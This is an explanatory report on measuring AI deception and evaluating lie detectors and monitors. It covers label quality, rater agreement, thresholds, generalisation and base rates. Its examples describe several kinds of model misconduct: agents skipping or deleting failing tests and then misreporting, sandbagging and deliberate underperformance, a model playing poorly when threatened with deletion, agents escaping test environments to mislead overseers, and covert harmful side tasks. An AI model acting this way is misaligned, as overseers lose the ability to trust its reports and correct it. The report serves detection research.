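The narrower target covers neither intent nor statements that are true but misleading. An agent that skips the failing tests and reports "all the tests I ran passed" has said nothing false. Smith and colleagues suggest asking follow-up questions and checking the answers for falsehoods. If asked whether it had skipped any tests, the agent would have to admit it, evade the question or lie.

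The target also depends on what the model believes rather than what is true, which can mislead raters. Suppose a model wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia but, under pressure, says the capital is Canberra. This is a knowing falsehood by Hollinsworth and colleagues' definition, but a rater who checked the answer would mark it correct.

Reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs also make it hard to label cases. A model can produce a false sentence out of habit, and it isn't obvious whether a line spoken in character is a falsehood at all. For *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models, half from the ordinary assistant and half from personas such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They label a statement a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant consistently says, even if it fits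 the persona, because a user reads the same false content whatever the model's motive. This makes the labels consistent, but a detector can score well on them by finding false content without being able to detect deceit.

### Instructing and training models to lie

The easiest way to obtain lies is to instruct a model to lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) did this in *Did you lie?* to build *Varied Deception*, a set of about 5,000 answers to trivia questions. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then had the model answer each one twice, once with a prompt encouraging honesty and once with a prompt encouraging it to lie. Some of the prompts involve role-play, which may lead the model to believe its false answer, so they use the set mainly to compare detectors with one another. The researchers at the FAR.AI workshop rated simple transcripts of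 instructed deception low because they considered them too easy or too unlike realistic deception.

Researchers can also train a model to misbehave, which gives them a "model organism" with a known flaw. The training guarantees the behaviour, but it doesn't establish what the model believes. A model that has learned to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes the sky is some other colour. Cooney and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One family had been trained to underperform on tests, and its developers wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

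A hidden belief should affect tasks that do not ask about it. Cooney and colleagues trained some models to believe that the user is a woman and others that the user is a man, and trained them to deny knowing the user's gender when asked. They then gave the models tasks where gender mattered indirectly, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. Models built on Qwen 3.5 27B showed the trained belief in 60 percent of these cases on average, and those built on Qwen 3.6 27B in 78 percent. Even a perfectly consistent model would score below 100 percent, because it could complete some of the tasks without using the belief. An earlier model from other researchers, trained to believe that the user is female, assumed a male user 23 percent of the time, which suggests a much weaker belief.

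Checking for the belief is circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a kind of lie detection. The test set therefore includes only liars that some method can expose, and those that no method can expose may be the most worrying.

### Written reasoning and real incidents

A model's chain of thought sometimes states a plan to deceive, and Smith and colleagues regard this as generally unambiguous evidence for labelling the case as deceptive. But if labels come only from the chain of thought, any deception that doesn't appear there is labelled honest, and a detector that only recognises deceptive wording can look perfect. More capable models may need to write down less of their planning, or may learn to keep it out of their chain of thought.

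When Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on their trained models, they discarded runs in which the reasoning gave no clear sign of the hidden belief. An LLM judge that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.82, compared with 0.65 for the best detector without access to the reasoning. The researchers attribute part of the judge's lead to this selection of cases.

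Cases from real use can include evidence of what an agent did as well as what it said. In a plain conversation, a model may contradict itself, and nothing shows which statement it believes. But if an agent deletes a failing test and then reports that it left the tests alone, its action contradicts its report. Real incidents usually have many possible explanations, though, and Smith and colleagues doubted in 2025 that current models deceived strategically in natural settings. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite incidents from 2026 in which agents escaped their test environments and tried to mislead people, apparently aware that their overseers would object. There are now more real cases to study, but someone still has to investigate each one before labelling it.

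A team that lacks labelled examples of strategic deception might instead build a detector on simple cases. The detector might also work on strategic deception, and Smith and colleagues do not predict that it will fail, but the team would need the missing examples to find out.

Games such as Among Us, in which some players have a reason to lie, avoid part of the problem. The rules establish each player's role, and Smith and colleagues point out that researchers can measure whether a detector helps a player win without labelling any statements. The researchers at the FAR.AI workshop rated such games highly. The detector may still learn to recognise who has the liar's role rather than lies, so the test should include other games.

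### Agreement between raters

Most of these methods end with somebody reading transcripts and applying a definition. If two people apply it independently and often disagree, the labels are unreliable. Suppose that two raters read the same 1,000 transcripts and each flags 20, with these invented results:

| | Second rater flags | Second rater does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
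| First rater does not flag | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

They agreed on 980 transcripts, or 98 percent, but 970 of those were transcripts that neither flagged. Of the 30 that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 10.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect if each rater had flagged the same number of transcripts at random. Both would flag a given transcript with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and both would pass it with probability 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604, so p_e is 0.9608. Kappa is therefore

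κ = (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the raters achieved about half of the possible improvement over chance. If each rater had flagged 500 transcripts, with the same 98 percent agreement, kappa would have been 0.96.

Kappa is undefined if both raters use the same single label for every case, because p_e is then 1 and the formula divides by zero. This happened for some groups of cases in *When Agents Collude* (2026), where a human and an LLM judge agreed on every label across 700 runs. The agreement in those groups cannot show whether the judge would recognise a case that should get the other label.

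Labellers can also have a high overall kappa but agree much less on one topic. For *DECOR* (2026), two specialists labelled 600 scenarios for deception and reached a kappa of 0.836 on the models' responses. For responses about education, kappa was 0.554, because the specialists found it hard to tell a strategically vague answer from a teacher's simplification. More careful reading might not have helped, since the definition was unclear for those responses.

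### Checking an LLM judge

Human labelling is slow, so researchers usually have people label a sample and then test whether an LLM judge can reproduce their labels. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a careful version. Two annotators labelled 60 items without seeing the judge's output and settled their disagreements. The researchers used 30 items while developing the judge's instructions, and labelled the other 30 only after fixing them. They accepted a judge only if it reached a kappa of at least 0.70 on both sets and if people rejected no more than 15 percent of its lie labels. (The paper calls this second figure a false-positive rate, but it is one minus precision.)

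GPT-5.1 passed, with 92.8 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.815. Its raw agreement is lower than that of the two raters in the table, but its kappa is much higher because the labels were split more evenly. Each set had only 30 items, so a few different verdicts could have changed the result.

A judge's agreement with people is easier to interpret when reported alongside people's agreement with one another. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), two people reached a kappa of 0.792 with each other, and the judge reached 0.709 with people. In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), two researchers at first agreed on 92 percent of one kind of response and 90 percent of another, and a third settled the disputes. The best judge matched the final labels 94 percent of the time. The final labels all look equally certain in the dataset, although close to one in ten started as a disagreement, so the initial agreement rates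 are worth publishing too.

Agreement among several LLM judges is weaker evidence, since they may share the same mistakes. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) gave several models the same instructions, and the two strongest independent judges reached a kappa of 0.80. The paper warns that "Agreement between judges is not accuracy", because nobody knew which responses were deceptive.

### How wrong labels change the score

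Suppose the first rater in the table was right about every transcript, and a detector reproduces her verdicts exactly. This perfect detector would appear to have 50 percent sensitivity and 50 percent precision when scored against the second rater, because he missed ten true cases and flagged ten innocent ones. Cooney and colleagues likewise warn that some of their own labels may be wrong, so a perfect detector might not get a perfect score on their data.

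A small rate of wrong labels matters more when true cases are rare. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74 percent of the labels in their dataset are wrong, which matters little there because half of the transcripts contain falsehoods. If the same share of labels were wrong among 1,000 transcripts with 20 true cases, about 7 transcripts would be wrongly labelled deceptive, making up roughly a quarter of all the deceptive labels. They made the estimate by comparing the labels with the verdicts of one model, Claude Fable 5, so it would miss any mistakes that the labels and the model share.

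Wrong labels can also make a detector look better than it is. If an LLM judge supplies the labels, a detector that repeats the judge's mistakes is scored as correct on them. Smith and colleagues considered replacing MASK's labels with the verdicts of a judge that reads the whole transcript, but that judge would then score 100 percent by definition, and a probe would be marked wrong wherever it was right and the judge was wrong.

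### Cases that the detector did not flag

Operators often label only the transcripts a detector has flagged, since those are already in the reviewers' queue. This is enough to measure precision but not sensitivity. In the earlier example of 1,000 conversations, the detector flagged 125, of which 80 were true cases, and missed 20 true cases among the 875 it did not flag. A team that reviewed only the flagged conversations would measure the precision correctly, at 64 percent. It would see none of the 20 missed cases and might conclude that the detector catches everything, although its sensitivity is 80 percent.

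The remedy is to review a random sample of unflagged conversations as well. If the team checks 125 of the 875, it should expect to find about 3 of the 20 missed cases. Each unflagged conversation in the sample stands for seven, so 3 misses represent about 21, and the estimated sensitivity is 80 out of 101, or 79 percent. Without this weighting, the estimate would be 80 out of 83, or 96 percent. The weighted estimate is still rough because it rests on so few misses. Finding one miss would put sensitivity at 92 percent, and finding six would put it at 66 percent.

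Labelling only flagged cases also makes comparisons with other detectors unfair. If the team treats every unflagged case as innocent, a new detector that finds the 20 missed cases will seem to have raised 20 false alarms. The team should also mix flagged and unflagged conversations and hide the old detector's scores from reviewers, who might otherwise favour that detector by letting a high score decide a doubtful case.

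## Measure the detector's errors where it will be used

A team can measure a detector's error rates by running it on labelled cases. These rates describe the detector's performance on those cases at the threshold the team chose. An operator needs the error rates for its own traffic at the threshold it will use, and these can be much higher.

### A high AUROC can hide missed cases

The AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, but an operator uses only one, and usually a strict one because most of the traffic is harmless. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, gave AI agents everyday tasks such as returning an online purchase, and added obstacles or conflicting instructions. An LLM judge checked each agent's report to the user against the log of what it had done. The researchers trained a probe to detect false claims in the reports. The probe's AUROC was 0.979 on 332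 runs by Google's Gemini models, but at a threshold with a 1 percent false positive rate, it caught only 7 of the 37 runs that contained a false claim. It caught 21 at 2 percent and all 37 at 5 percent.

Those false positive rates are measured per turn, but the catches are counted per run. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If each turn had an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, 56 percent of honest 16-turn runs would raise at least one. With a 1 percent chance per turn, about 15 percent would. Turns in the same run probably resemble each other, which would lower these figures, but an operator that reviews whole runs should still count false alarms per run.

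A detector with a perfect AUROC can still miss harmful cases. In *SITO*, Tuzhykov (2026) audited Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that platforms use to screen messages for fraud, bullying and other harms. On English messages about gambling, its risk scores separated harmful from harmless messages perfectly, for an AUROC of 1. The service still recommended no action on 14.4 percent of the harmful messages because of the rule that converts scores into recommendations.

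Test sets also usually contain a much larger share of harmful cases than real traffic. About half of the messages in Tuzhykov's audit are harmful, so precision measured on them is far higher than it will be on real traffic. The false positive rate can change too if the harmless cases in the test are easier or harder to classify than the operator's own.

### Fix the threshold in advance

A team should choose the threshold on one set of cases and measure errors on another. To aim for a false positive rate of 1 percent, it can score a sample of innocent conversations from its own traffic, find the score that 1 percent of them exceed, and use that score as the threshold in the test. If the team picks the threshold after seeing the test scores, it is reporting the best result available in hindsight.

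The sample has to be large. If the detector flags 10 of 1,000 innocent conversations, its actual false positive rate could plausibly be from 0.5 to 1.8 percent.

Small details in how the threshold is set can greatly change a detector's measured performance. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on a model's activations under contrasting instructions to be honest or to deceive, and reported that it caught at least 96 percent of deceptive responses at a 1 percent false positive rate. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they could reproduce this result only by copying a discrepancy between the published method and the released code. The published method averages the probe's scores over each text, then finds the threshold that 1 percent of texts exceed. The code instead pooled the scores of individual tokens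 from all the texts and took the threshold from those. After Cooney and colleagues corrected the threshold, the same probe caught 73.2 percent of deceptive responses in a role-playing test, down from 96 percent.

A threshold that suits one kind of text may also be wrong for another. Cooney and colleagues set the thresholds of three detectors so that each flagged 1 percent of a standard set of ordinary chatbot answers. They then tested them on models they had instructed to lie and on models they had trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. The first detector is the probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The second is a probe that reads the model's activations as it answers "did you lie?" The third asks the model 50 unrelated yes/no questions and classifies the pattern of its answers. The table shows the results.

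| Detector | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

On the trained lies, both probes have an AUROC of 0.75, but their balanced accuracy differs. The Goldowsky-Dill probe still ranks lies above honest answers fairly often, but it does little better than chance when its threshold is set using ordinary answers. Reporting only the AUROC would make the two probes look equally useful.

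Hollinsworth and colleagues set each detector's threshold using the innocent steps in their test data. This is a reasonable way to compare detectors, since all of them get the same advantage, but an operator would not have the detector's scores on those steps in advance.

*What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* reports that researchers disagreed about whether papers must state the intended balance between false alarms and misses. Seven voted to require it, five thought it desirable but not required, and two thought it neither. One participant suggested requiring it for deployed detectors but not for research papers. That seems sensible, because a deployed detector already has a threshold and its errors affect people.

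### Test on unfamiliar kinds of case

Teams often make a test set by shuffling their labelled cases and holding some back, so the test cases closely resemble the training cases. To find out how a detector handles new kinds of case, a team has to keep every example of some kinds out of the training set and test on those.

Earlier lie detectors had failed on new kinds of lie, perhaps because developers had trained them on lies that the model had not produced itself. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) therefore collected models' own lies for *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They built 12 settings designed to get models to say something false, and gathered about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families.

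Some of the settings came from MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's statements with and without pressure. In a chess setting, the researchers told the model it would be deleted if its rating rose above a limit, and it then chose a poor move. In another, they starred the correct answers to a few example questions, then starred a wrong answer to a new question. If the model chose that answer and justified it without mentioning the star, they counted the explanation as a lie. Other settings tested whether a model would abandon a belief to agree with the user.

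Hopkins and colleagues first labelled cases using simple signals, such as whether an answer changed after the user expressed an opinion, but answers sometimes change at random. When GPT-5 reviewed the cases with more information about each, about 25 percent of the labels changed. In a check of about ten cases per category, GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 60 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the category. The researchers write that they find it difficult to trust even their best labels.

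They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie. They trained on half of the lie types and kept the other half for testing. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the original model. Adding more varied training data did not help, and most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples. A team that had mixed all the lie types across training and testing would probably have reported a figure close to 0.95.

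Asking a larger model worked better. Qwen3-235B, with no extra training, reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Gemma 3 27B without fine-tuning scored between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the type of lie and the wording of the prompt. Models were better at judging whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than at answering "Did you lie?" Some cases were easy, however, because the system prompt told the model to lie and a monitor with the whole conversation could read that instruction. Even so, a team considering training its own detector should first test a large model with a plain prompt.

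### Why the lie detectors did not transfer

One of the three explanations Hopkins and colleagues offer is that a model may have no access to the reasons for its own answer. In the star setting, the star may determine the model's choice while a separate process writes the explanation from the content of the question. The model would then be making up a plausible reason rather than hiding the real one, and training could not teach it to report something it cannot detect. The better results from questions about "the AI in this conversation" are consistent with this explanation, since reading a transcript requires no introspection. The researchers did not test it by examining the models' internal workings.

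Another possibility is that some of the labelled lies were reflexes, such as switching to the user's view when unsure of an answer. A detector trained on such cases would learn to recognise agreement. The labels give some support to this explanation, since the GPT-5 review left 46 percent of them unstable in the setting that tested whether models favour messages presented as their own.

The pressure may also have changed what the model believed, for instance when it played a company's press officer. The detector would then learn to recognise a change of context, which could explain why detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play.

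Reflexes and changed beliefs would both make some of the labels wrong, which casts doubt on the test scores as well as the training.

Under all three explanations, a detector could score well on familiar lies by learning what a particular setting looks like. The results fit this. Training on one kind of denied ability helped with the chess cases, where the model also hides an ability, and training on some kinds of flattery helped with other kinds of flattery. Detectors trained on other types of lie almost never recognised deliberate underperformance.

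The study covers only one method of fine-tuning, and all the lies in it come from constructed settings. It does not show that every detector will fail on new kinds of cases.

### Probes on unfamiliar lies

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) allows a similar test of probes. It includes both instructed lies and lies from models trained to lie, using open models such as Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. In one setting, the researchers trained models to do badly on yes/no questions when the prompt contained a phrase from a certain family, then tested them with phrases not in the training data. Cooney and colleagues report that the Goldowsky-Dill probe and the unrelated-questions detector both had balanced accuracy close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

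Some of that failure may come from the benchmark. One of its settings uses multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model gave the right one when the question was phrased harmlessly. If the answer key is wrong, an answer labelled a lie may be correct. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the key for the Llama cases, and it disagreed with the key in 13 percent of the cases labelled honest and 34 percent of those labelled lies.

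Training on more varied data sometimes helps. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) studied Gemma 3 models and concluded that standard probes are fragile because their training data is narrow. Probes trained on text in several styles averaged an AUROC of about 0.98 on styles that were not in the training data, but a new writing style is a smaller change than a new kind of lie.

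Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single general-purpose probe improved the AUROC by only 0.032. Using the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108, but they chose those probes after seeing the results. They recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them and train probes for those.

Hollinsworth and colleagues have the best evidence that a general probe can work. They trained probes on 28 families of examples and tested them on agents that were supposed to do an ordinary task while secretly carrying out a harmful one. Their best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 and 0.980 in two sets of test environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena respectively. In SHADE-Arena, performance was still improving at the full training set of about 153,000 examples. Hopkins and colleagues found no benefit from more varied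 training examples, but they used far fewer examples and a broader definition of a lie, so the studies do not contradict each other.

The newer result calls for some caution. The probes score the model's activations after a follow-up question, and in BashArena the researchers had to ask specifically about a "hidden side task" because more general questions caused false alarms in long runs. They also tested probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was above 0.90 for five of them, but only 0.63 for a model trained to do badly at mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has the goal when asked, and the AUROC did rise to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. But they looked for this explanation after the probe had failed, and did not check the other models' labels as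 closely. Across the eight models, a simple measure of how readily the model admitted to lying had a median AUROC of 0.913, about the same as the probe's 0.908.

Twelve of the 15 workshop participants voted to require tests on unfamiliar cases. One group proposed that anyone who trains a detector should test it on at least two different kinds of data and say what kind of data it is meant for.

### Include difficult innocent cases

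The test should include innocent cases that look like true ones. For the detector that flagged the office conversation, these could include a user writing a novel about a paranoid clerk, a user asking whether another chatbot's reply is sensible, or a user describing how a chatbot encouraged a friend's suspicions. Changing a true case just enough to make it innocent is also useful. For example, the woman's message could stay the same while the chatbot replies that there may be an ordinary explanation.

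Tuzhykov used several such types in his audit. He had language models write 2,332 messages and conversations about six kinds of harm. About half were harmless, including genuine bank warnings, friendly bets, educational texts, victims' accounts of past scams, and harmful messages with the harmful part edited out. The edited messages were hard to write. An LLM judge checked the cases and rated 38 of the first 71 edited messages written by Gemini as still harmful, compared with 4 of 90 written by Claude, so Tuzhykov had the faulty ones rewritten.

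On the final set, the service flagged 10 of 171 edited messages and 8 of 624 legitimate messages on the same topics as the harmful ones. It flagged none of the educational texts, past incidents or unrelated everyday messages. The false positive rate across all English cases was 1.3 percent. Three of the six categories had no false alarms, but each had fewer than 120 harmless cases, so the true rate could be as high as 3.2 percent.

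Whether a case is innocent depends on what a flag is supposed to show. Tuzhykov wanted to determine whether a moderator should be alerted, so he labelled a bystander's report of ongoing bullying as a true case, even though the bystander had done nothing wrong. For a detector meant to identify bullies, the same message would be an innocent case.

### Report errors by subgroup

An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups of cases. Tuzhykov's audit found that the service caught 88.6 percent of harmful English cases. Across all languages, it caught 95.1 percent of messages from perpetrators and 89.9 percent from victims describing ongoing harm, but only 63.6 percent of reports from third parties. A platform that depends on bystanders to report abuse would miss more than a third of these reports. The main test did not use the service's optional settings meant for handling reports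 of harm.

The share of cases the service caught also varied by type of harm. It caught 58.8 percent of cases of "love bombing", in which a scammer showers someone with affection, and 66.7 percent of cases involving rumours and exclusion. In both types, the person causing harm may not have asked for anything yet.

Language made less difference than one might expect. The service caught 92.6 percent of harmful cases written in Ukrainian and 97.9 percent of those in Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian, although there were only 95 Surzhyk cases. It wrongly flagged 4.3 percent of harmless messages originally written in Ukrainian, compared with 1.3 percent in English. All seven Ukrainian false alarms were edited versions of harmful messages, so the editing may have caused them rather than the language.

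The service's detection rate also varied with which model wrote the messages. It caught 93.6 percent of harmful cases written by Claude and 89.5 percent of those written by Gemini, which together wrote nearly all of the test. It caught only 19 of the 28 written by Qwen, or 67.9 percent. The Qwen sample is small, but it suggests that the main results may be too optimistic for messages written by people, which the audit did not include.

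A company hired by the service's vendor commissioned and funded the audit. The vendor could correct factual errors in the paper but had no editorial control. Tuzhykov was also the only human who checked the labels.

### Retest after every change

Some detectors give different answers to the same input. Tuzhykov ran all 2,332 cases through the same release of the service three times, and 74 of them (3.2 percent) got different decisions across the runs. A team needs to know how large this random variation is before it can tell whether an update has made a difference.

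The vendor was publishing new releases almost daily. One kept the same model but changed the software that prepares its input and processes its output. Tuzhykov tested this release with a new option that tells the service where a message came from, but he left the option out for 443 cases, so those requests were identical to the earlier ones. Among them, 18 harmful cases gained a flag and 2 lost one. Between two runs of the old release, only 2 had gained a flag and 4 had lost one. The share of harmful cases that the service caught rose from 90.0 to 97.3 percent and the false positive rate from 2.2 to 3.1 percent, so a platform that relied on the earlier test would have had the wrong figures for both.

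The share caught across all cases also rose, from 90.5 to 94.3 percent, but it fell from 92.9 to 87.6 percent for messages that Tuzhykov marked as coming from a helpline. Seven of these messages lost their flags, and four of the seven were third-party reports. According to the vendor's guidance, such settings can lower the urgency of a response. Since the release and the setting changed together, the audit can't show how much each one affected these messages.

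A team can check an update to the detector by running the old version several times on a fixed set of labelled cases to measure random variation, then running the new version on the same set and comparing the decisions case by case. It should also check the false positive rate on a fresh sample of innocent traffic, because the old threshold may no longer suit the new scores. Recording the detector's version with every flag lets reviewers know which error rates apply.

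The detector also needs retesting when the monitored model changes, even if the detector's design stays the same. Probes depend on a model's activations, so Cooney and colleagues trained a new one for each model. Probes trained on the original Goldowsky-Dill data had a balanced accuracy on instructed lies of 0.95 for Qwen 3.5 27B but 0.84 for its successor, Qwen 3.6 27B. Probes trained on the more varied data from Natarajan and colleagues scored 0.82 for the older model and 0.92 for the newer one. A team that chose its training data by testing on the older model would have picked the worse option for the newer one.

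## Work out how probable the trace is after a flag

A reviewer with a flagged transcript wants to know whether the trace is there. Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is, based on the detector's sensitivity, its false positive rate and the base rate of the trace.

### Odds before and after a flag

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to odds of 1 to 9,999. Let T mean that a transcript contains the trace and F that the detector flagged it, and read the vertical bar as "given". Then

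P(T | F) = P(F | T) × P(T) / P(F)

P(not T | F) = P(F | not T) × P(not T) / P(F)

Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(F) and leaves

P(T | F) / P(not T | F) = [P(T) / P(not T)] × [P(F | T) / P(F | not T)]

The odds after the flag equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. For a detector, the likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate.

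Suppose an operator has a million transcripts, and 100 of them contain a reply that confirms an unfounded belief. The detector has a sensitivity of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent. These numbers are invented. The detector flags 95 of the 100 true cases and 9,999 of the 999,900 others. The likelihood ratio is 95, so a flag raises the odds from 1:9,999 to 95:9,999, or about 1:105. Precision is 95 out of 10,094, or about 0.9 percent.

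The flag is strong evidence, but the trace was so improbable beforehand that it is still improbable afterwards. Better sensitivity would hardly help, because precision would reach only 1 percent even if the detector caught all 100 true cases. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1 percent instead would raise precision to 8.7 percent.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson made this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer systems. He imagined a small installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if the software caught every intrusion, its false positive rate would have to be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2 percent would be real. Several systems whose published results he reviewed had false positive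 rates ten to a thousand times higher than his scenario required.

### Reading the false positive rate backwards

A 1 percent false positive rate means that a detector flags 1 percent of innocent transcripts. In the example, that is 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent transcripts, and these make up 99 percent of the 10,094 flagged transcripts. Someone who concludes from the false positive rate that a flagged transcript has a 1 percent chance of being innocent is confusing P(flag | innocent) with P(innocent | flag). Psychologists call this mistake of ignoring the base rate the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson admits that the size of the effect surprised him too.

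The mistake is easy to miss on a typical test set. If half of the transcripts contained the trace, about 1 percent of the same detector's flags would be wrong, so the backwards reading would be nearly right. Many test sets have a large share of true cases. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or malfunctioning agents, such as agents that have followed instructions an attacker planted in a web page or email. In the test sets that also included normal cases, attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the samples, and none of the eleven evaluations varied that share.

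Abbasi and colleagues then calculated how precise their own detectors would be if 2 percent of sessions were attacked. Despite an AUROC of 0.879, one detector would have a precision of only 7.6 percent, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. It detected 77 percent of attacks but also flagged 19.2 percent of innocent sessions. Another detected 68 percent of attacks but would have a precision of 23.8 percent, because it flagged only 4.5 percent of innocent sessions.

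Research on automated lie detection has had the same problem. In *Advancing the Assessment of Automated Deception Detection Systems*, Twitchell and Fuller (2019) looked at systems that screen people for deception or malicious intent, when most of the people screened are honest. They found that researchers often compared techniques without considering the base rate or the consequences of errors, and argued that this makes the systems look more accurate and useful than they are.

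### Adding a second reviewer

Since most flags are false, the operator passes all 10,094 to a second reviewer, either a person or an LLM judge. This reviewer keeps 90 percent of the true flags and 5 percent of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of 18. That leaves about 85 true flags and 500 false ones. Precision rises to about 15 percent, and a case that both the detector and the reviewer flag is worth a person's time.

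Now suppose the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the detector. For example, both might mistake a novelist's writing about a paranoid character for real conversation. The reviewer still keeps 90 percent of the true flags, but it keeps 60 percent of the false ones.

| | Trace present | Trace absent | Share with the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the detector | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
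| Also kept by the first reviewer | 85.5 | 500 | 14.6% |
| Also kept by the reviewer with shared mistakes | 85.5 | 5,999 | 1.4% |

The second reviewer's agreement now multiplies the odds by only 1.5. An operator that tested this reviewer on randomly chosen innocent transcripts might well have measured a false positive rate of 5 percent, because few of those transcripts would be fiction about paranoia. The operator would then have multiplied 95 by 18 and claimed a precision of 15 percent, about ten times the true figure.

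The odds formula still holds for two detectors if the second likelihood ratio comes from the cases that the first one flagged:

odds after both flags = odds before × LR of the first × LR of the second, given that the first fired

Innocent transcripts reach the reviewer's queue because they resemble true cases. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) similarly argues that when researchers build a dataset from a detector's output, the same rule produces the false entries and the true ones, so the errors share features with the real cases and don't behave like random noise.

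### Correlated judges

Operators often ask several LLM judges for a verdict and treat agreement among them as independent confirmation. Two recent studies measured how far such judges are from being independent.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, although fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9 percent of the time (odds of about 10 to 1). Unanimous verdicts from independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time (about 10,000 to 1).

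A common summary of this loss is the effective number of judges,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are uncorrelated, n_eff equals n, and if they are identical, it equals 1. Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied judges that choose the better of two responses. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but were worth only 1.4 independent judges because they shared a larger proportion of their errors. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

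Choosing judges from different companies may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found almost the same error correlation between leading models from the same provider (0.40) as between those from different providers (0.42). Mixing strong and weak models worked better, with a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of a leading model and a small open one. But the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models (91.5 percent against 93.3 percent) because its extra members were worse judges.

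The average correlation can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct labels on pairs where a group of judges with a shared bias already favoured the wrong response. As they reversed more labels, the majority became less reliable, but the correlation among the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent. They recommend checking the judges against a small set of cases with trusted labels to find the mistakes the judges share. Neither study tested monitors for harmful behaviour, so these figures may not apply to them. An operator can measure its own figures by running the second reviewer on human-labelled flags from the first detector.

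A reviewer with different evidence is less likely to repeat the detector's mistakes. If a detector flags an agent's report because of its wording, a second model reading the same wording may well agree. Someone who runs the agent's code relies on different evidence, and could be wrong only for other reasons.

### From the trace to harm

So far, the calculation gives the probability that the trace is present. The probability of harm takes one more step, which adds up the two ways in which a flagged case can involve harm:

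P(harm | flag) = P(trace | flag) × P(harm | trace, flag) + P(no trace | flag) × P(harm | no trace, flag)

Suppose that a tenth of true traces lead to harm and that false flags never do. For cases kept by the first reviewer, the probability of harm is then 0.146 × 0.1 + 0.854 × 0, or about 1.5 percent, which is between 8 and 9 of the 585 cases flagged twice. For cases kept by the reviewer who shares the detector's mistakes, it is about 0.14 percent, and after the detector's flag alone it is about 0.09 percent.

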